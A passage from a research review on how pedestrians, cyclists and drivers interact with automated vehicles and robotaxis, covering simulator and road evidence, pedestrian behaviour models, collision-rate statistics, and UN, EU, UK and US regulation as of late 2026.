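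Road studies of following distance mostly agree with the simulator studies. Rahmani and colleagues cite an experiment with a university's automated car and analyses of recorded traffic in which drivers followed AVs more closely than ordinary cars. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) cites a field experiment in which drivers also accepted smaller gaps around an AV, and attributes this to drivers exploiting the AV's defensive behaviour.

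Jiao and colleagues, whom Rahmani and colleagues cite, argue that the shorter distances may instead come from how AVs drive and how their sensors collect the data. In another experiment, only people who believed in the technology followed the AV more closely. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) describes earlier findings that drivers responded differently to AVs only when they could recognise them. This fits the simulator result that drivers changed the gaps they accepted at a T-junction when they could tell which cars were automated.

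### People who test the car

Some people step out to see whether an AV will stop. In September 2026, Carscoops' *PSA* reported on a video of a man who hid behind a pole and jumped into the street in front of a Tesla Cybercab, a robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals. The car stopped, and he made two similar attempts. A driver stuck behind the Cybercab had to change lanes, so the stunt also put other people at risk.

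The video shows that this happens but not how often, and people rarely film pedestrians who cross normally. In Nordhoff and colleagues' interview study, ten people described taking advantage of AVs, but that does not show how common the behavior is either.

In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) had 27 people each cross the path of a small automated vehicle 20 times. The vehicle did not always give way. For safety, it moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and participants had to take small steps to slow them down by a similar amount. Every half second during a conflict, the vehicle randomly selected full or half speed, using odds from a game-theoretic model that made slowing more likely as the two got closer. The small chance of not yielding is meant to stop people from pushing in front every time.

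Pedestrians won 57% of the contests. This figure is a poor measure of how bold they were, because the experimenter started the vehicle closer after each pedestrian win and farther away after each loss, which pushes the result towards an even split. The model fitted their behaviour best when a "crash" was only as bad for them as losing three seconds. People would give up far more time than that to avoid being run over, so they were probably avoiding an uncomfortably close encounter, as the researchers suggest.

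The safety passenger had to make three emergency stops. The participants who caused them said they had been deliberately testing the passenger's reactions and would have been less aggressive without a safety passenger. This is direct evidence that some people act more aggressively when they feel sure a vehicle will stop, as Şahin and colleagues' headset experiment suggested. But three incidents at very low speed cannot show how common this behaviour would be on a street.

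Reports of close calls are also anecdotal. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found close calls between Waymo cars and both pedestrians and cyclists. Separately, a father in San Francisco said that a Waymo nearly ran over his two-year-old daughter, who had fallen on a crosswalk. *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the car stopped within 13 feet (4 metres) of her and that Waymo maintains it would not have hit her.

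Cars in several simulator experiments stopped only 3 metres from the participant. A car that stops as designed can still frighten people, and a gap of 4 metres can feel very different when the person in the road is a small child who cannot get out of the way.

### The signals robotaxis carry

Robotaxis have the same lights as other cars, and 33 of Nordhoff and colleagues' participants mentioned AVs using turn signals, headlights or hazard lights. All the AVs in Chang and colleagues' study also had a rooftop light that showed when the car was driving itself. Berge and colleagues wrote in 2024 that, with a few exceptions, AVs lacked the kind of external displays researchers test. Some fleets may have added signals since then.

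A light that shows only that a car is automated does not show whether it will stop. On the Braunschweig track, a steady light of this kind did not make people cross sooner, and they rated the van's behaviour as less safe with it than with no light (4.4 compared with 4.9 out of 7). This may be because they had learned that a pulsing light meant yielding, so a steady light on a braking van confused them. On a street where nobody expects a pulse, a steady light might do no harm.

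### How the road evidence compares with the simulators

| Finding in simulators | Evidence from real vehicles | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Movement matters more than the label "automated" | the Chemnitz shuttle's braking and stopping point mattered, its apparent driver did not | yes, on early results |
| A display that people understand saves a second or two | about one second on a test track | yes, but not tested on robotaxis |
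| People cross sooner when a car brakes early | no gain on the test track | no |
| People step out in front of AVs they expect to stop | some do, but more interviewees described caution | partly |
| People get bolder with experience | trust reportedly rose in the robotaxi zone, with no results on behaviour | unclear |
| Drivers follow AVs more closely | similar results in field tests and recorded traffic | mostly, but the cause is disputed |

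The disagreement about stepping out may arise because residents, unlike Şahin and colleagues' participants, have no guarantee that AVs will always yield. Some residents have also seen AVs keep going when they should have stopped. If AVs become more predictable, more pedestrians may behave like the simulator participants.

None of these road studies tested what people do when a display is wrong, or whether they apply one car's signal to traffic in another lane. The cyclists in Delft met a car that approached slowly and stopped, so it is unknown whether the simulator findings about a car turning across a cyclist's path hold on a road. The robotaxi-zone experiment included only two people over 55.

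## What the results can contribute to safety assessment

An experiment can show that a display makes people cross a second sooner, but a regulator has to decide whether the whole vehicle is safe enough to drive among the public. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. The proposal described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an entry on a website that summarises UN papers on vehicle rules, requires manufacturers to test their vehicles in simulation, on tracks and on real roads. They also have to write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, and keep monitoring the vehicle after launch.

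| Kind of evidence | What it is good for | How other people's reactions enter |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | repeating rare and dangerous situations many times | behaviour models play the other road users |
| Track tests | checking real sensors and brakes | dummies or staff follow a plan |
| Road tests | unplanned encounters | real people react, but dangerous moments are rare |
| Crash records | actual harm | the outcome includes their reactions, but rarely the reasons |
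| Safety case | connecting the rest | the manufacturer has to justify its assumptions about what people will do |

Other road users' reactions matter most in simulation, because road users in replayed recordings can't respond to what the automated vehicle does. Suppose a pedestrian in a recording waited because a human driver kept going. If the automated vehicle in the replay brakes, the recorded pedestrian still waits, although a real one might have crossed. A behaviour model, a computer model of a road user fitted to data, can supply the missing reaction. But if its virtual pedestrians get out of the way more reliably than real ones do, a dangerous vehicle will appear safe in the simulation.

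### From 40 near-collisions to a virtual pedestrian

Nie, Li and colleagues (2021) show how to start building such a model in *Safety envelope of pedestrians upon motor vehicle conflicts*. They had 22 people walk across a virtual zebra crossing, where a car suddenly appeared about 2.2 seconds before it would reach them. Stopped vehicles hid the car at first in one scene, while nothing blocked the view in the other. The team tracked people's whole-body movement in 40 encounters and worked out when each person saw the car, began to react and got clear.

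| | Stopped or stepped back | Ran forward |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 13 | 9 |
| Share who avoided the car | 85% | 67% |
| Time from noticing to reacting, if they avoided it | 0.17 s | 0.24 s |
| Typical movement | slowed from 1 m/s at 2.4 m/s², then walked backwards at 1 m/s | accelerated at 7.4 m/s² to 1.8 m/s |

In two of the other encounters people were startled and stepped sideways, and in 16 they did not react at all.

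Nie and colleagues used these figures to map the area around a car from which a pedestrian cannot escape. They suggest that a car could check such a map while driving, and that steering as well as braking would shrink this area.

A simulation can use the same figures to control a virtual pedestrian. Suppose the pedestrian is walking at 1 m/s towards the path of a 1.9-metre-wide car travelling at constant speed. The pedestrian takes 0.51 seconds to notice the car, the average when nothing blocked the view, and then moves as in the table. The results below treat the pedestrian as a point.

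| Time until the car arrives | Where the pedestrian cannot escape (calculated) |
|---|---|
| 1.2 s | from 0.9 m short of the car's path to 0.4 m inside it |
| 1.5 s | from 0.7 to 0.2 m short of the car's path |
| 2.0 s | nowhere |

This model greatly underestimates the danger because its reaction times come from people who escaped. It predicts that a car that appears two seconds away is harmless even if it never brakes. People who noticed the car but were hit took 0.41 seconds to react. With that delay, the danger zone for a car that appears 1.5 seconds away grows from 0.5 to 1.1 metres.

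The model also needs to include pedestrians who never notice the car. When stopped vehicles blocked the view, 12 of 22 people did not notice the car, and 11 of them were hit. The paper's headline figure, that 70% of pedestrians avoided a collision, covers only the 24 encounters in which people reacted.

Nie and colleagues report that most of their encounters fit the calculated boundaries, but they calculated those boundaries using the range of reaction times and speeds from the same encounters. A model for safety tests should also predict the behaviour of people who weren't in the original study, preferably on a real road. A model tested only in the simulator will reproduce the simulator's errors, such as people's reliance on distance.

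An escape model covers only emergencies. For ordinary encounters, a test also needs a model of who goes first. The game-theoretic models fitted to the Leeds pairs are candidates.

Recorded traffic could supply much of the data for safety assessment, but it has gaps. For *Evaluating a VR System for Collecting Safety-Critical Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (2023), Weng, Mukoya and colleagues interviewed four people who work with such recordings. One said most of the data was uneventful. Another, a test engineer at a large AV company, said the company's system often mistook traffic officers standing in the road for pedestrians about to cross.

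Weng and colleagues had 62 people jaywalk, walk beside traffic and use a crosswalk in a headset. On average, participants gave a score of 5.3 out of 7 for how closely their behaviour and experience matched real life. In a separate survey, 290 people compared paths from the headset with real ones and mostly could not tell them apart. This is encouraging, but a path can look natural even if the person set off half a second late. The study also excluded children and people with physical disabilities, two of the groups that the researchers say are missing from existing data.

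### A real shuttle and a live cyclist

A live test needs no behaviour model, because a person plays the other road user. In *Evaluating Interactions between Automated Vehicles and Cyclists*, the AV on the test bench was a shuttle bus. Motors at the wheels imitated road resistance, and another device pushed back against the steering. The shuttle's front camera filmed a screen showing the virtual street and the cyclist's avatar, so the software had to find the cyclist in a camera image and steer, brake or accelerate in response, as it would outdoors.

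In 12 trials, a cyclist rode a straight line with a stop, a circle and a double lane change, each twice on a proving ground and twice on the rig. The target speed was 4.5 km/h, about walking pace. The shuttle ran a simple program that followed the nearest person and started or stopped when that person raised a hand. The trials therefore tested the rig and did not show whether an AV's driving software yields correctly to cyclists.

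The picture filmed by the shuttle's camera showed the cyclist's braking about 0.2 seconds late. At 4.5 km/h, that is an error of 25 centimetres, but a cyclist at 18 km/h covers a metre in that time, which could change whether the software brakes in a close encounter at a junction. The rig also supplied only camera images, so testing a vehicle that relies on radar or lidar would require simulated signals for those sensors too.

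A simulator with live participants cannot produce millions of encounters, since each one takes a person's time, so it may be most useful for checking behaviour models. Researchers could run the same right turn with a live cyclist and a model cyclist, then see whether the AV has to brake as hard for both.

### A standard test for displays

Researchers have tested displays with so many different tasks, speeds and questionnaires that a manufacturer could choose a test that suits its own design. Kaß, Schoch and colleagues (2020) proposed a common procedure in *Standardized Test Procedure for External Human–Machine Interfaces of Automated Vehicles*. The tester first identifies the traffic situations the display is meant for. Participants then meet the AV in those situations, and the tester measures their behaviour and opinions against set requirements for effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction.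 The tester can also compare these encounters with ones without a display.

This would make results easier to compare, but usability is only part of safety. People can follow an easily understood display into the road when it is wrong. A safety assessment should therefore also include failure trials, trials in which the vehicle brakes for something other than the participant, and trials with traffic in a second lane.

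The standards body ISO also provides design guidance. iTeh Standards' *Road vehicles — Ergonomic design guidance for external visual communication from automated vehicles* covers Level 4 and 5 vehicles built only for automated driving, including cars, trucks and buses. It contains advice on designing visual signals but does not set a test that the signals must pass.

### A risk calculation with invented numbers

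To use an over-reliance result in a safety case, a manufacturer has to combine it with how often the display is wrong and whether the car can still stop:

chance of a collision = chance of a wrong signal × chance that the person steps out because of it × chance that the vehicle then fails to stop

All the numbers below are invented.

| | Wrong signal | Person steps out | Vehicle fails to stop | Collisions per million encounters |
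|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 1 in 10,000 | 20% | 1% | 0.2 |
| More careful pedestrians | 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 1% | 0.05 |
| Vehicle has not detected the pedestrian | 1 in 10,000 | 20% | 50% | 10 |

If a fleet had a million encounters a day, the starting values would mean about 73 collisions a year. Training that made pedestrians a quarter as likely to step out would reduce this to about 18.

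The last row matters more. Measuring the three chances separately and multiplying them can understate the risk, because one fault can affect both the display and the brakes. If an AV signals that it is stopping for someone farther down the road and has not detected the pedestrian at the kerb, it is less likely to brake when that pedestrian steps out. If the 1% failure rate comes from tests in which the AV had detected everyone, using it here would understate the risk by a factor of 50.

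Simulator experiments can supply only the middle number, and that number depends on the situation. The manufacturer has to get the other two from tests of its own vehicle. A full comparison would also count the collisions that a correct display prevents.

### What zero collisions can rule out

People are on the road at the moment of a failure often enough for a small experiment to estimate the rate. In the CAVE experiment, 19 of 53 people were on the road at the first failure (95% confidence interval roughly 24 to 49%). Collisions are much rarer, so a small experiment in which none occur provides little evidence about their rate.

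If the chance of a collision in each crossing is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent crossings is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so seeing no collisions is reasonably compatible with any collision rate below that.

The Leeds pairs had no collisions in 1,279 encounters. If the encounters were independent, the true collision rate could still be as high as 3/1,279, or about 1 in 430. At that rate, someone who crossed in front of two cars a day would be hit more than once a year.

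The encounters were not independent, because each pair met 40 times and some pairs behaved more cautiously than others. A common correction divides the number of encounters by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number per pair and *ρ* is the share of variation that comes from differences between pairs. Differences between pairs accounted for 43% of the variation in who went first. The share for collisions is unknown, but if it were also 43%, the 1,279 encounters would provide only as much information as about 72 independent ones, and the upper limit would be around 4%.

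To rule out a collision rate of 1 in a million crossings, researchers would need three million independent crossings without a collision. Even if each person's repeated trials were independent, that would take 60,000 people at 50 trials each, and the result would still apply only to the simulator.

### What the rules require in December 2026

The new UN rules exist in two forms because countries approve vehicles differently. Global Technical Regulation 26 sets a common baseline, and each country decides how to put it into law. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve a vehicle type before it goes on sale. It is not yet in force. The UN notified governments of it on 30 July (United Nations, 2026), and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months.

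| Rules | Status | Required level of safety |
|---|---|---|
| UN | global regulation approved, Regulation 185 awaiting the end of the objection period | no unreasonable risk, at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver |
| EU | in force since 2022, amended in March 2026 | no more risk than manual driving in comparable services and situations |
| UK | Automated Vehicles Act passed in 2024 | at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers |
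| US | no federal rule specific to automated driving, voluntary guidance under revision | manufacturers certify that vehicles meet the general safety standards |

The law firm Shoosmiths summarises the UN standard in *UN automated driving regulation*. In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), another law firm, Sidley, quotes the draft's requirement that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". The draft set no numerical limits for this. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests.

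AVs also must not disrupt traffic unreasonably. According to a British proposal from April 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, an AV may still make other road users adjust their speed in normal situations, such as when it joins a main road. This leaves open how much adjustment is too much, which experiments with drivers could help to settle.

None of these rules requires experiments on how pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers react. The closest is a European Commission proposal from April 2026 for guidance on the UN rules, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). The proposal says tests should capture a sufficiently broad range of other road users' behaviour and characteristics, and it encourages manufacturers to explain their number of participants with calculations. An experiment with 40 students would be hard to defend on either point.

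The guidance creates no new obligations, and the UN forum received the full document only in November 2026. The Commission proposed another revision the same day, which removed references to user numbers and statistical methods from the guidance on testing how people inside the vehicle take over control.

The EU rules cover vehicles in set areas, on fixed routes and in automated valet parking. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) includes signalling and "gesturing" in its definition of the driving task. It also counts danger from other road users' "reasonably foreseeable misuse/errors" as part of the system's operational safety. Simulator results could therefore be used in safety assessment even without a compulsory experiment. Once researchers have shown that people step out because of a false signal, a manufacturer can hardly argue that nobody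 could have foreseen it. The narrower March 2026 amendment removes the limit on how many vehicles with automated valet parking a manufacturer can have approved, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026).

The UK's Act sets how safe the vehicles have to be but leaves the details to a statement of safety principles, on which the government called for evidence in 2025. The Act does not prescribe experiments to prove that the vehicles are safe enough. In the US, NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) invited views on the UN draft in January, and Sidley considers it almost certain that the US will not copy the text into its own regulations. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance. Possible topics include safety cases, testing and human-machine interfaces, and the comment period runs until July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

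### Which external lights are allowed

The first version of the UN rules has no provisions on external displays. According to UN papers listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the working group has put these displays on its list for a second phase, with draft proposals due by January 2029. That phase begins with a meeting in The Hague on 7 December 2026, and the agenda, also on GlobalAutoRegs, includes interactions with other road users.

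Regulators are closer to agreeing on a marker lamp, which shows only that a vehicle is driving itself. Earlier UN recommendations let each country require, allow or forbid the lamp, despite objections from the carmakers' association OICA, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs. A draft regulation from September 2026 specifies that any such lamps must be blue-green and tentatively lets countries keep banning them, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Carmakers do not want the lamp to be compulsory and have raised safety and security concerns.

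In October, Japan proposed that the lamps stay on without flashing and be compulsory at the front and rear of any vehicle that uses them. It cited surveys in four countries in which about 70% of respondents wanted to be able to tell automated from manual driving. That preference is not evidence that the information makes anyone safer, and the steady light on the van in Braunschweig did not help people cross sooner.

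The displays that save pedestrians time are those that change when the car yields, and they face a higher regulatory barrier. An expert group at UNECE, the UN body that hosts the vehicle forum, has discussed the principle "prohibited if not allowed" for fitting lamps, under which a manufacturer could not add a pulsing light band unless a rule allowed it. In the US, individual states grant some permissions. California and Nevada granted Mercedes-Benz exemptions for turquoise marker lights in 2023, but those lights also show only that the car is driving itself.

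### What robotaxi crash records add

Crash records measure actual harm, which simulator studies cannot do. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), most of them Waymo employees, compared the company's driverless cars with human drivers in the same cities across 56.7 million miles, up to January 2025. The cars were involved in 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. These results are much stronger evidence about the safety of those cars than any virtual-reality experiment with 40 participants.

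Researchers cannot tell from the records why the rates are so low. The cars may detect people sooner or drive more cautiously, but pedestrians may also be more careful around them, as 19 of the 52 people in the US interview study said they were. If this caution is part of the reason and wears off as AVs become familiar, crashes could become more common even if the cars drive exactly as before. Researchers can check whether caution is wearing off by having people meet the same car over many sessions and recording whether they look less or step out sooner.

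Crash records also cannot reveal much about displays that robotaxis do not carry, or about another company's cars.

Pedestrian deaths are so rare that even a large automated fleet could not quickly show that its death rate was below average. About 7,300 pedestrians died on US roads in 2023, and vehicles travelled about 3.2 trillion miles, which is roughly one death per 440 million miles. By the same 3/*n* reasoning, a fleet would need to drive about 1.3 billion miles without a pedestrian death to show that its rate was below that average. The average also includes motorways, where there are few pedestrians, so a fair comparison for city driving would need a different rate.

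Near misses happen more often than crashes and could give an earlier warning. In October 2026, the European Commission presented a test of near-miss measures on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs. Distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and time to collision scored 0.83. But the data came from human drivers, and an AV may safely follow at a distance that would be dangerous for a person. Distance to the vehicle ahead also does not describe an encounter with a pedestrian. To assess those encounters, a fleet operator could use its sensor recordings to count how often people step out before the car has begun to yield, and check whether this becomes more common over time.
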